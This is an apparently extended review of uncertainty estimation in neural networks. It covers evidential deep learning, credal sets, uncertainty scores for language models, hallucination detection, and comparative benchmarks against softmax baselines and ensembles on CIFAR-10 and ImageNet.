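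The experiment used far fewer. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a classifier on single CIFAR-10 labels and corrected it with 5,000 images from CIFAR-10H, using up to 100 groups. On the other 5,000 images, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate with more labels per image (k), and going beyond two labels gave a significant gain. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects cropped closely or seen from unusual angles, which people still recognised easily. Those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures that annotators disagreed on.

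### What tests with single labels miss

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test of second-order outputs, called epistemic calibration, that needs only one label per input. It applies to problems with two outcomes. Among inputs that get the same second-order distribution, the variance of that distribution should equal the average squared gap between probabilities drawn from it, φ, and the observed frequency of the outcome, r. But this gap splits into two parts:

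$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r-\varphi)^2\bigr] = (r-m)^2 + \text{Var}(\varphi)$$

where m is the mean of the distribution. The variance appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the condition holds exactly when m = r, as Hoarau also proves. The test therefore can't tell whether the spread has the right size. Someone who describes a fair coin as "certainly two-headed or two-tailed, with equal chances" passes, and so does someone who describes a trick coin as certainly fair.

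It is still stricter than ordinary calibration, because the mean must be right separately for each predicted distribution. Overconfidence on inputs with a wide spread doesn't cancel out underconfidence on inputs with the same mean but a narrow spread. In Hoarau's CIFAR-10 experiment, which tested each class against all the others, dropout did well, and random forests were the worst of the Bayesian and ensemble methods. Given the equation, these rankings reflect how well calibrated the average predictions are, not how trustworthy the spread is.

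Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues published a calibration test for set-based outputs in August 2025. Hoarau cites it among methods that estimate calibration continuously instead of sorting predictions into bins. Any calibration test for sets that uses one label per input can also pass sets that exclude the true probability. For the trick coins, a set containing only the probability 0.5 is calibrated, even though each coin's true probability is 0 or 1.

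### How often credal sets contain the human label frequencies

With repeated labels, one can check directly whether a credal set contains the observed class frequencies. Hofman and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10H and found that higher coverage required larger sets. They also tested three methods, each using ten networks, on smaller datasets. MiceBone contains microscope images of bone tissue with about 15 labels each, QualityMRI contains MRI scans of varying quality, and a synthetic dataset contains images of coloured circles and ellipses, some deliberately ambiguous. The table gives the share of images whose label frequencies all fell between the lowest and highest predicted probabilities, followed by the average width of those ranges.

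| Method | MiceBone | QualityMRI | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal ensemble | 3.6%, width 0.12 | 26.7%, width 0.13 | 30.5%, width 0.12 |
| Credal wrapper | 2.9%, width 0.14 | 23.3%, width 0.13 | 29.6%, width 0.12 |
| Relative likelihood | 4.5%, width 0.16 | 83.3%, width 0.67 | 8.4%, width 0.09 |

High coverage came only from sets so wide that they ruled out little. But the test is harsh, and some sets may contain the true probabilities yet miss the observed frequencies. With 15 labels, the observed frequency of a class whose true probability is one half has a standard error of 0.13, about the width of a typical range. If all the annotators give an image the same class, a set whose highest probability for that class is 0.99 also counts as a miss, because the tolerance is only 0.005.

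Noise is probably not the whole explanation. The networks' average predictions differed from the label frequencies by 0.17 to 0.30 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). Errors that large are hard to cover with ranges about 0.12 wide.

### Cost, dependence and unfamiliar inputs

Collecting several labels per input takes a lot of work. The effort behind CIFAR-10H could have provided one label each for half a million images, and Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how to choose between more labels per input and more inputs. Correcting or testing a finished model takes fewer labels, since only the held-out data need several per input. In some applications, an input can't be labeled more than once. A patient's treatment succeeds or fails once, and the result for a similar patient isn't a second draw for the same input. Repeated labels are easy to get in distillation,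 because one can sample a teacher model's answers any number of times, and the student's uncertainty then describes how well it has learned the teacher's distribution of answers.

The answers also have to be independent given the input. Suppose a scan is so ambiguous that each doctor has a 50% chance of recommending a cast, but the second doctor copies the first 20% of the time. The chance that both recommend a cast rises from 0.25 to 0.30, and the estimated variance rises from 0 to 0.05. Even with a perfectly calibrated pair predictor, this copying would be mistaken for the model's lack of knowledge. Independent annotators can also share a misconception, in which case the model learns the distribution of their answers and not the facts.

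These guarantees describe averages over groups of inputs from the same source as the calibration data, so they don't cover OOD inputs. If a network gives a picture of a shoe the same output as clear photographs of dogs, it also gives the shoe the same small variance. Johnson and colleagues measured calibration on images from the same source as the training data, and Ahdritz and colleagues list OOD detection as an open question. Detecting that the shoe is OOD would still require a separate check, such as the density of the network's features.

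## Evidential outputs for language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. At each step it computes a logit for every token, applies softmax and picks the next token. Researchers have used evidential outputs with language models in two settings. In multiple-choice tasks, the classes are the option letters, so K is four or five and the answer is a single token. In open-ended text, K is the size of the vocabulary and an answer takes many classifications, one for each token.

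Multiple-choice questions and open text generation both differ from image classification. In multiple-choice questions, the letter B stands for a different answer each time, so evidence for B has no fixed meaning. In open text, several tokens can be correct at once. A model asked to name a US president can continue with "Barack" or "George", and splitting the probability between them doesn't show that it lacks knowledge.

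### Evidence across a whole vocabulary

Because EDL adds one count to the evidence for every class, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a strength of 100,000 before the network has produced any evidence. If all the evidence e goes to one token, that token reaches a probability of 0.9 when

$$\frac{e+1}{e+100{,}000} = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 899{,}990$$

With four answer options, 26 units of evidence are enough. A softplus output grows roughly in line with its logit, so the vocabulary case needs a logit of about 900,000. With an exponential output, it needs a logit of only 13.7. Replacing the added 1 with a smaller constant c, as Chen and colleagues do for images, would reduce the evidence needed to about 9cK, or 9 units if c is 1/K.

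The added counts also tie vacuity to confidence. Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, proves that the highest probability can be at most 1 − (K − 1)/S. If a token has a probability of 0.99, S must therefore be at least nearly 10 million, and vacuity can be at most about 0.01. Such a model can't express a confident guess based on little evidence, which is when a separate measure of evidence would be most useful.

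### Evidential fine-tuning with an information bottleneck

*Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (Li, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025) avoids the vocabulary problem by using only the logits of the answer letters. Its method, IB-EDL, fine-tunes a language model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

An information bottleneck trains an internal quantity Z to be informative about the label Y while keeping little information about the input X. It maximises $I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$, where I is mutual information and β sets the trade-off. In IB-EDL, Z is the vector of logits for the options. The Dirichlet formula converts these logits directly into label probabilities, so the method doesn't have to learn an approximation for that step, as bottlenecks in earlier layers do. For each question:

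1. The model outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for every option.
2. The method draws 20 sets of logits from these normal distributions and sets $\alpha_k = \text{softplus}(z_k) + 1$.
3. Training minimises EDL's expected squared error, averaged over the draws, plus a penalty for moving away from a standard normal distribution:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[L_{\text{SE}}(\alpha)\bigr] + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{k}\bigl(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 2\ln\sigma_k\bigr)$$

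At test time, the method averages the 20 draws before computing the Dirichlet. The language model runs only once, and the extra output layer adds about 2% to the computation.

The $\mu_k^2$ term limits the evidence for the correct option, which the original EDL penalty does not limit, so β in effect caps the model's confidence. Suppose the network always gets a kind of four-option question right and gives the other options no evidence. Ignoring the random draws, the loss is lowest at about 11 units of evidence when β is 0.001, which gives the correct option a probability of about 0.79. When β is 0.0000005, the loss is lowest at about 88 units, which gives a probability of 0.97. Li and colleagues used 0.001 for Llama2-7B on ARC-C, a set of hard school science questions, where the model was 68% accurate. They used 0.0000005 for Llama3-8B on SciQ, an easier science set, where it was 94% accurate.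 They chose β by grid search for each model and dataset, so the method's good calibration may come partly from matching this cap to the model's accuracy.

### Calibration and the missing baseline

Li and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on six multiple-choice datasets covering science, common sense and reading comprehension. They compared IB-EDL with ordinary fine-tuning, dropout, an ensemble of three models, several evidential methods and Laplace-LoRA, which fits a normal distribution around the trained LoRA weights and averages predictions over it. On average, IB-EDL was at least as accurate as the other methods, and it had the lowest calibration error in most cases. When they scrambled 30% of the training labels for Llama2-7B, IB-EDL was 59.1% accurate on ARC-C, compared with 51.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 56.1% for the ensemble.

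The comparison left out temperature scaling. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (Akturk, Sahin and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the IB-EDL paper, added it and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the same six datasets. Temperature scaling beat IB-EDL on cross-entropy in five of the six, and on calibration error in five. The table averages each study's results over the datasets. BLoB learns a distribution over the LoRA weights during fine-tuning. The Duo adds the logits of a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, to the main model's, using two weights fitted on held-out data.

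| Method | Llama3-8B: accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Cross-entropy | Qwen2-7B: accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.3 | 11.4 | 0.95 | 90.7 | 8.7 | 1.16 |
| Ensemble (three; two for Qwen) | 87.2 | 10.3 | 0.87 | 90.9 | 6.8 | 0.92 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 86.8 | 6.6 | 0.46 | 90.6 | 6.7 | 0.70 |
| EDL | 86.8 | 7.6 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| IB-EDL | 87.7 | 3.4 | 0.45 | 90.8 | 5.1 | 0.36 |
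| Temperature scaling | – | – | – | 90.7 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| BLoB | – | – | – | 91.1 | 4.4 | 0.42 |
| Duo | – | – | – | 90.9 | 2.6 | 0.31 |

Applying temperature scaling to IB-EDL changed its cross-entropy by at most 0.014, which is consistent with the bottleneck already having had the same effect. The Duo still improved on temperature scaling and needed only about 1.22 times the computation of the main model. The ensembles look poor partly because nobody rescaled them. Their members share the same overconfidence, and averaging removes little of it.

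### An extra answer option in the OOD tests

IB-EDL's OOD detection results looked even better than its calibration results. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and used ARC-C and its easier companion ARC-E as OOD data. Detecting OOD questions by vacuity gave an AUROC of 0.926 for ARC-C and 0.948 for ARC-E, compared with 0.627 and 0.582 for the ensemble's highest probability.

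McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, found that the released code scored the ARC questions as if they had five options, although 99.5% of them have four, as do the familiar questions. Rerunning the code with the correct number lowered IB-EDL's AUROC from 0.967 to 0.670 for ARC-C and from 0.961 to 0.596 for ARC-E. In a separate implementation, McNamara kept every prediction the same and changed only the vacuity formula for the OOD questions, from 4/S to 5/S. This multiplied their vacuities by 1.25 and raised the AUROC for ARC-E from 0.545 to 0.972.

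McNamara traces the setting to the Laplace-LoRA code and argues that comparisons between methods are still valid because all of them used it. That seems too generous, because a softmax model can give an unused fifth letter almost no probability, whereas an evidential model has to give it at least one count, which lowers its confidence on the OOD questions. After the correction, IB-EDL is close to the 0.631 and 0.581 that Li and colleagues reported for ordinary fine-tuning.

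These are weak results for vacuity, but the ARC questions resemble the training questions and may hardly count as OOD. Mathematics questions are a clearer test. IB-EDL's vacuity had an AUROC of 0.865 on them in the released code and 0.723 in McNamara's version. The highest probability from the same models had higher AUROCs, 0.914 and 0.870. McNamara ran each method only once per implementation, so the exact values are uncertain.

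### Reading evidence from a trained model's logits

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, skip training altogether. Their method, LogTokU, takes the K largest logits at each step and uses them directly as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, $\alpha_k = z_k$. K is now the number of leading tokens kept and not the size of the vocabulary, which avoids the scaling problem. The aleatoric score, AU, is the Dirichlet's expected entropy, and the epistemic score is a form of vacuity:

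$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(z_k + 1)}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\text{AU}\cdot\text{EU}}$$

R is the reliability of the token. For a whole answer, LogTokU averages R over the few least reliable tokens.

The two scores are supposed to separate four situations. High AU with low EU means the model has strong evidence for several continuations, as with the presidents. High AU with high EU means it has little evidence for any. Low AU with high EU means it favors one continuation on little evidence, and low values of both mean it has strong evidence for one.

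Suppose K is 2 and the leading logits are 20 and 18. The EU is 2/40 = 0.05, the AU is 0.679 and R is 29.5. With logits of 30 and 28, the EU is 0.033, the AU is 0.684 and R is 43.9. The EU falls because it equals 1/(1 + the average leading logit). The softmax probabilities over these two tokens are 0.88 and 0.12 in both cases, but the Dirichlet means are 0.53 and 0.47 in the first and 0.52 and 0.48 in the second. LogTokU's Dirichlet therefore doesn't describe uncertainty about the model's own prediction. That would require exponentiating the logits, as Malinin and Gales do.

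Ma and colleagues tested LogTokU on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using six Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They counted an answer as correct if it scored high enough on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. The AUROC for separating correct answers from incorrect ones averaged 0.730 for LogTokU, 0.675 for token entropy and 0.648 for token probability.

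In another experiment, the models labelled the emotions in tweets and could offer a second label, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong. Using EU to decide when to offer the second label gave Llama2-13B a normalised score of 86.2%, compared with 74.9% using entropy. For Llama3-8B, the scores were 97.6% with EU and 94.8% with entropy.

### Does the level of the logits mean anything?

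Pretraining with cross-entropy doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, yet that level strongly affects LogTokU's score. Ma and colleagues reply that cross-entropy can be rewritten as an evidential loss plus terms that restrain the logits. But the rewritten loss still equals cross-entropy. When all the logits rise by the same amount, the evidential loss cancels any increase in the restraining terms, so training still doesn't favor one level over another.

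The logits may still be informative in practice. Their overall level depends on initialization and on penalties such as weight decay, and it may not vary much between inputs. If it doesn't, a high average among the leading logits means that those tokens score far above the rest of the vocabulary, but the full softmax distribution contains the same information. Subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary before computing the score would show whether the overall level adds anything.

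Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, accept that cross-entropy doesn't determine the Dirichlet's strength and train a small separate network to set it. The network takes the language model's last hidden state and produces a multiplier A for the logits z, so A varies with the input. The Dirichlet parameters are softplus(Az) + b, where b is also learned. The language model stays frozen. Chun and colleagues report that the method preserves accuracy and gives better uncertainty estimates than other add-on methods on image classification and question answering. However, the training target has the same strength for every labelled example, so the network can't learn from it that the language model was trained on more relevant text for one question than for another.

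Wang tested this kind of knowledge directly by training a small model on *Moby-Dick*, one character at a time. The output separates the prediction from the strength S by setting α = Sm, where m is an ordinary softmax output, so S can be small even when the prediction is confident. Wang counted how often each string of eight characters occurred in the training text. With a standard evidential loss, the correlation between strength and count was 0.001 after adjusting for confidence. Wang then trained a model with ordinary cross-entropy and a second loss that fitted the strength to the counts for 80% of the strings. On the remaining 20%, the correlation was 0.201. When two of these remaining strings had the same prediction and nearly the same confidence, this model gave the more common one a higher strength 82% of the time. Adding the same count loss to the evidential loss gave a correlation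 of only 0.022.

Vacuity from this supervised model could also detect strings that never occurred in training, with an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.490 for entropy from an ordinary model. The strength can therefore carry information about the training data if that information comes from something other than the next-character labels. This is difficult to scale up because long passages rarely repeat exactly, so a large model would need another definition of relevant text.

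### Comparing sampled answers by meaning

Semantic entropy is the best-known alternative for open-ended answers. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, one samples several answers to the same question and uses a language inference model to group those that imply each other. The score is the entropy of the groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{m} p_m \ln p_m$$

where $p_m$ is the share of answers in group m. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, two Lyon and one Marseille, the semantic entropy is 0.802 nats. If all ten mean Paris in different words, it is zero, although every answer is a different string.

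Sampling several answers takes much more computation than reading logits. Ten samples need ten generations and up to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another. LogTokU needs one generation, as does IB-EDL after fine-tuning. A small sample can also miss possible answers. If the model gives a second answer 20% of the time, five samples will miss it 33% of the time, and the uncertainty estimate will then be zero. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, by Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, addresses this by allowing for meanings that didn't appear in the sample.

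Semantic entropy also differs from evidence because it measures how the model's answers spread over meanings, which is a first-order distribution. A request to name a random president produces high semantic entropy even if the model knows them all, and a misconception that the model repeats every time produces none. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as detecting only a subset of hallucinations, known as confabulations.

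This helps explain why semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of only 0.544 in Ma and colleagues' experiment. TruthfulQA contains many questions on which a model can be consistently wrong, so the result may not carry over to other questions. Even on those, though, sampling many answers may not be necessary. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combines the average and maximum token entropy from a single generation. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this score performed about as well as methods that sample many answers. It uses only softmax probabilities, so a detector that works from a single generation doesn't need a Dirichlet.

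### From uncertain tokens to false answers

All the single-generation scores for open text estimate an answer's reliability from the uncertainty of its tokens. One problem is that much of this uncertainty is about wording. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.99, the exact text has a probability of only 0.37, even if every likely alternative means the same thing. Another problem is that each token's probability is conditional on the earlier tokens. Once the model has written "Barack", "Obama" is nearly certain to follow, even if Obama is the wrong answer.

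Averaging over the whole answer can also hide a single wrong date among dozens of reliable words, a problem that *TDGNet* (2026) describes as diluting local errors. LogTokU's focus on the least reliable tokens helps, but not when the model is confidently wrong, because then no token stands out as unreliable.

Even a perfect measure of training support wouldn't show whether an answer is true, since a popular myth may appear in the training text thousands of times. Wang's experiment shows a simple version of this problem, with about 56% of the supervised model's errors following strings it had seen in training. In selective prediction, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.515 for vacuity and 0.283 for entropy. Combining the two didn't improve on entropy alone.

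One can instead train a detector on labels that mark which tokens are wrong. *UT-ACA* (2026) does this for Llama-3.1-8B, using both its logits and hidden states. The detector was more reliable than two simple scores computed from the logits. The spread of the ten largest logits missed most of the tokens labelled as unknown or hallucinated, and the gap between the top two performed close to chance. The labels came from a larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the detector can also learn that model's mistakes.

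## Measured against the softmax baseline and ensembles

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own method against competitors they had chosen and trained themselves. Mucsányi and colleagues in 2024 and Hofman and colleagues in November 2026 instead each ran many methods under one protocol. In both benchmarks, evidential classifiers made more mistakes than a plain softmax network when each could abstain on its most uncertain images.

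### The November 2026 benchmark

Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with three runs each. On ImageNet they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet, for 20 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 they trained the smaller ResNet-18 from scratch for 200 passes. The ensembles had ten members.

Selective prediction was scored by rejecting the images with the highest total uncertainty and averaging the accuracy over all rejection rates. OOD detection used each method's epistemic score where it had one. The near-OOD sets for ImageNet were SSB-hard, whose classes resemble the 1,000 training classes, and NINCO, whose 5,879 images people had checked one by one to make sure none showed a training class. The far-OOD sets contained texture close-ups and photographs of plant and animal species. For CIFAR-10, the near set was CIFAR-100, and the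 far sets contained handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

The table shows the selective prediction score (SP) and the AUROC for near and far OOD images. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the weights of a trained network.

| Method | ImageNet SP | ImageNet near | ImageNet far | CIFAR-10 SP | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
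| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| EDL | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.987 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior Network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.989 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
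| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| DUQ | – | – | – | 0.992 | 0.857 | 0.902 |

The selective prediction scores are easier to compare as error rates. On ImageNet, the ensemble was wrong on an average of 6.5% of the images it kept across all rejection rates, compared with 7.3% for the plain network, 9.3% for EDL and 12.1% for the Posterior Network. The corresponding error rates on CIFAR-10 were 0.3% for the ensemble, 0.7% for the plain network, 1.3% for EDL and 1.1% for the Posterior Network.

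EDL was behind the plain network in every column, but not always by a clear margin. For far-OOD images on CIFAR-10, the gap of 0.022 was no larger than the standard deviation of EDL's three runs. On ImageNet, the gap was 0.036 and the standard deviations were at most 0.005. The Posterior Network barely beat guessing on either kind of OOD image on ImageNet.

DDU was the best single-pass method on CIFAR-10, where it slightly outperformed the ensemble on far-OOD images. On ImageNet, it scored well below the plain network on near-OOD images, at 0.681 against 0.777. Hofman and colleagues recommend it to users who lack the compute for an ensemble. Judging by their own ImageNet scores, the Laplace approximation or temperature scaling is a better choice for OOD detection, since both beat DDU on near and far images and also need only one trained network.

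The labels "near" and "far" don't always match how hard a dataset was for the ensemble. Its AUROC was higher on NINCO, a near set (0.849), than on two far sets, textures (0.825) and the species photographs (0.815). Its low near-OOD average comes entirely from SSB-hard, where it scored 0.717.

### Different scores from the same networks

The credal wrapper in this benchmark used the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. It beat the ensemble at OOD detection only because it measured uncertainty by the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set, while the ensemble used mutual information.

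Hofman and colleagues also tried two other ways of splitting the ensemble's total uncertainty. One is based on the Brier score. The other, the zero-one split, uses only the probability of the top class, and its epistemic part is zero whenever all the members choose the same class. Averaging their results for the two far-OOD sets gives the following AUROCs for one set of ImageNet networks:

| Epistemic score | Far-OOD AUROC |
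|---|---|
| Credal entropy gap | 0.828 |
| Mutual information | 0.820 |
| Brier split | 0.791 |
| Zero-one split | 0.758 |

The choice of formula changed the result by 0.070, more than the ensemble's 0.041 advantage over the plain network. With the zero-one split, the ensemble would have done worse than the plain network.

Hofman and colleagues call the formulas nearly interchangeable for selective prediction, which is true for most methods but not all. One exception is a variant that trains ten output layers on top of a single shared network. Its average error on ImageNet was 9.8% when it rejected images by entropy and 7.5% when it rejected them by the probability of the top class. That difference is larger than the gap between EDL and the plain network, and the comparison of formulas didn't include EDL, so some of EDL's deficit may come from ranking images by entropy. Entropy ranking can't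 explain the Posterior Network's deficit, because that method already used the top probability.

In another example, temperature scaling lowered the selective prediction score on ImageNet from 0.927 to 0.914 while improving OOD detection, even though it never changes the predicted class. Dividing the logits by a constant changes how much the hundreds of unlikely classes contribute to the entropy, and so changes the order in which the network rejects images. A user can reject images by the original entropy and flag OOD images by the rescaled one.

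### Choosing which images to label

The active learning test on CIFAR-10 began with 1,000 labelled images. In each of nine rounds, the method chose another 1,000 to label, and the network was retrained from scratch. The score is the average accuracy over the whole process. A plain network scored 0.794 with random choices and 0.815 when it chose the images with the smallest gap between its top two classes. The ensemble scored 0.843, the Posterior Network 0.795, SNGP 0.739 and EDL 0.622.

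EDL did much worse than random choice, but this doesn't show that vacuity picks useless images, because the score also depends on how well the network learns from the labels it has. In a second test, on tabular data describing printed letters, EDL's average accuracy was 17.7%, compared with 93.4% for a plain network with random choices. By the final round, 11,000 of the 16,000 available examples had labels, so even a terrible selection rule could hardly have caused such a gap. The EDL network must have failed to train. SNGP and DUQ failed in the same way on the letters, with scores below 0.3, although DUQ was one of the best methods on CIFAR-10.

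Even with random selection, the ensemble did about as well as the plain network did with its best selection rule, so most of the ensemble's lead came from being a better classifier.

The results cast doubt on the idea that epistemic uncertainty should guide what a model learns next. On a synthetic dataset with five classes, the ensemble scored 0.783 when selecting by mutual information and 0.857 by total uncertainty, while a plain network selecting at random scored 0.875. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near class boundaries, where labels are useful. They also note that a selection rule can only be as good as the uncertainty estimate it uses, so poor estimates may explain the result even if the principle is sound.

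### How fair is the benchmark?

Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both the benchmark and the two papers by Bengs and colleagues that argue against evidential training. The benchmark presents its results as support for such critiques, so readers may reasonably wonder whether it tested the evidential methods fairly.

The settings leave some doubt about the results because Hofman and colleagues mostly took them from the original papers and did not tune each method for each dataset. For EDL on CIFAR-10, they raised the weight of the KL penalty over 100 training passes until it reached 1. Chen and colleagues found that removing this penalty improved both accuracy and OOD detection on the same dataset. On ImageNet the final weight was 0.01, and the benchmark doesn't show how other values would have performed.

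Starting from pretrained weights also favours some methods. The ImageNet network had learned its features with an ordinary softmax output, and the evidential and Gaussian process versions had 20 passes to adapt those features to a new output layer. The ensemble was also at a disadvantage, because its ten members all started from the same weights and differed only in the randomness of fine-tuning, so they probably disagreed less than ten independently trained networks would have.

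In its inventors' 2022 paper, SNGP beat a plain network at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, but in this benchmark it lost, at 0.847 against 0.872. The paper used softmax confidence as the score, while the benchmark used mutual information computed from 100 random draws of the logits.

The strangest result is the Natural Posterior Network's AUROC of 0.220 for far-OOD images on CIFAR-10. The method ranked the images largely backwards, and reversing its ranking would give 0.780. Shen and colleagues also found AUROCs far below 0.5 for this method with mutual information, so a bug in one implementation may not explain the result. The result is still weak evidence of what a well-configured version could do.

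The best evidence for the broad pattern comes from a different group, Mucsányi and colleagues, who found something similar in a test more generous to the methods. They tuned every method, ran the best settings with five random seeds, and tried up to 14 ways of turning each output into a score. EDL and Posterior Networks still classified ImageNet less accurately than the other methods.

### Do the two uncertainties come apart?

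The 2024 benchmark was designed mainly to test whether any method gives separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The two parts of the usual entropy split had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 second-order methods.

Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is unavoidable because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet. A network trains on fewer of them, so both kinds of uncertainty should be higher for these images. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing human annotators' disagreement with each model's epistemic uncertainty, using a related way of splitting total uncertainty. The correlation was at most 0.45, so this effect seems too small to explain all of the correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty.

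This is a practical problem in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where a method's best score was often not the one that the theory assigns to epistemic uncertainty. A shallow ensemble, which has one shared body and several output layers, was the best second-order method at spotting corrupted images when the researchers could choose any score. When they had to use the epistemic part of its uncertainty, it did no better than a plain softmax network.

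These networks had finished training on a large dataset, so little epistemic uncertainty may remain. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that models trained on small samples could behave differently.

### Better at spotting errors, worse at avoiding them

Evidential methods won one task in the 2024 benchmark. EDL and Posterior Networks were considerably better than the other methods at giving wrong predictions a higher uncertainty than correct ones, as measured by AUROC. Most of the other methods scored within 0.014 of the plain network. But the two evidential methods did worse in selective prediction, which seems to test the same ability.

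An example shows how both can be true. Suppose two networks each classify 1,000 images:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors, ranked as most uncertain | 100 | 200 |
| Hidden errors, ranked randomly among the correct answers | 100 | 100 |
| AUROC for finding errors | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on all images | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy after rejecting the 200 most uncertain | 88.9% | 87.5% |

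Network B has the better AUROC because it makes 100 extra mistakes that are easy to spot. Rejecting them takes abstentions that network A can use on other images. When Mucsányi and colleagues compared evidential networks with others of similar accuracy, the evidential networks' advantage disappeared.

Error-detection AUROC therefore can't show that one classifier is safer than another unless their accuracies are close. It is still useful to someone who has to use a particular network and wants to know which of its answers to check.

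### A 2026 win over a five-network ensemble

Tang and colleagues report a clearer advantage for evidential learning. With CIFAR-10 as training data, their single VI-EDL network beat an ensemble of five networks at detecting house numbers (an AUROC of 0.936 against 0.873) and CIFAR-100 images (0.876 against 0.843). It was also more accurate, at 92.3% against 91.1%.

However, Tang and colleagues' softmax baseline was unusually inaccurate. Averaging five such networks apparently raised accuracy by eight points, whereas Malinin and Gales gained 1.4 points from an ensemble of five on the same dataset. Tang and colleagues also trained for at most 30 passes, while Hofman and colleagues used 200 with the same type of network. Hofman and colleagues' plain softmax network reached an AUROC of 0.872 on CIFAR-100, nearly equal to VI-EDL's. Their ensemble of ten reached 0.901 on CIFAR-100 and 0.948 on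 house numbers, both higher than VI-EDL's scores.

The paper also slightly misreports the size of VI-EDL's lead. VI-EDL's three CIFAR-10 AUROCs average 0.897, not the printed 0.913, and those of Re-EDL, the strongest rival, average 0.883, not 0.896. VI-EDL stays ahead after both corrections.

VI-EDL had its largest advantage on medical images. Tang and colleagues trained networks to recognise eight types of blood cell and used images of bowel tissue, kidney cells and abdominal organs as OOD data. VI-EDL's average AUROC was 0.753, compared with 0.517 for the ensemble and 0.437 for plain softmax. VI-EDL and the ensemble had similar classification accuracy, at about 90%, so better classification doesn't explain VI-EDL's advantage over the ensemble.

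Even so, there is reason for caution about using the method in a clinic, because VI-EDL was extremely confident about the unfamiliar images it failed to reject. At a threshold that accepts 95% of blood images, it wrongly accepted 25% of the kidney images, and its AUROC on them was 0.763. Under the usual definitions, both figures can hold only if the accepted kidney images typically got more evidence than about four fifths of the blood images did.

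### Calibration, on clean and corrupted images

Mucsányi and colleagues found that temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation gave much better calibration than the plain network on ordinary ImageNet images. Both methods use held-out labelled data to adjust their confidence. They only matched the plain network at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones.

An evidential network's calibration depends heavily on its design. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki compared six versions of EDL, with different losses, output functions and penalties, on four image datasets, and no version was best on all four. On CIFAR-100, the version with an exponential output was the most overconfident, with the largest share of incorrect predictions with a confidence above 0.8 (18.2%, compared with 5.3% for the best version). On a small dataset of skin lesions, the same version had the smallest share of the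 six.

A network can fail completely and still have a low expected calibration error. The evidential network mentioned earlier, whose accuracy collapsed to chance, had a calibration error of 0.25% on CIFAR-100, compared with 7.5% for a working network of the same design.

There is less evidence about calibration on shifted data. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the mildest of five levels of corruption. On ImageNet, the calibration of most methods barely changed, and EDL and the shallow ensemble became better calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the calibration of the plain network and the shallow ensemble got much worse.

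Calibration can improve under corruption if a network is underconfident. If a network is 78% accurate with an average confidence of 70%, its calibration gap is eight points. If corruption lowers accuracy to 72% and confidence to 68%, the gap shrinks to four points, even though the network has become worse at its task. This may be what happened to EDL, though the benchmark doesn't establish it.

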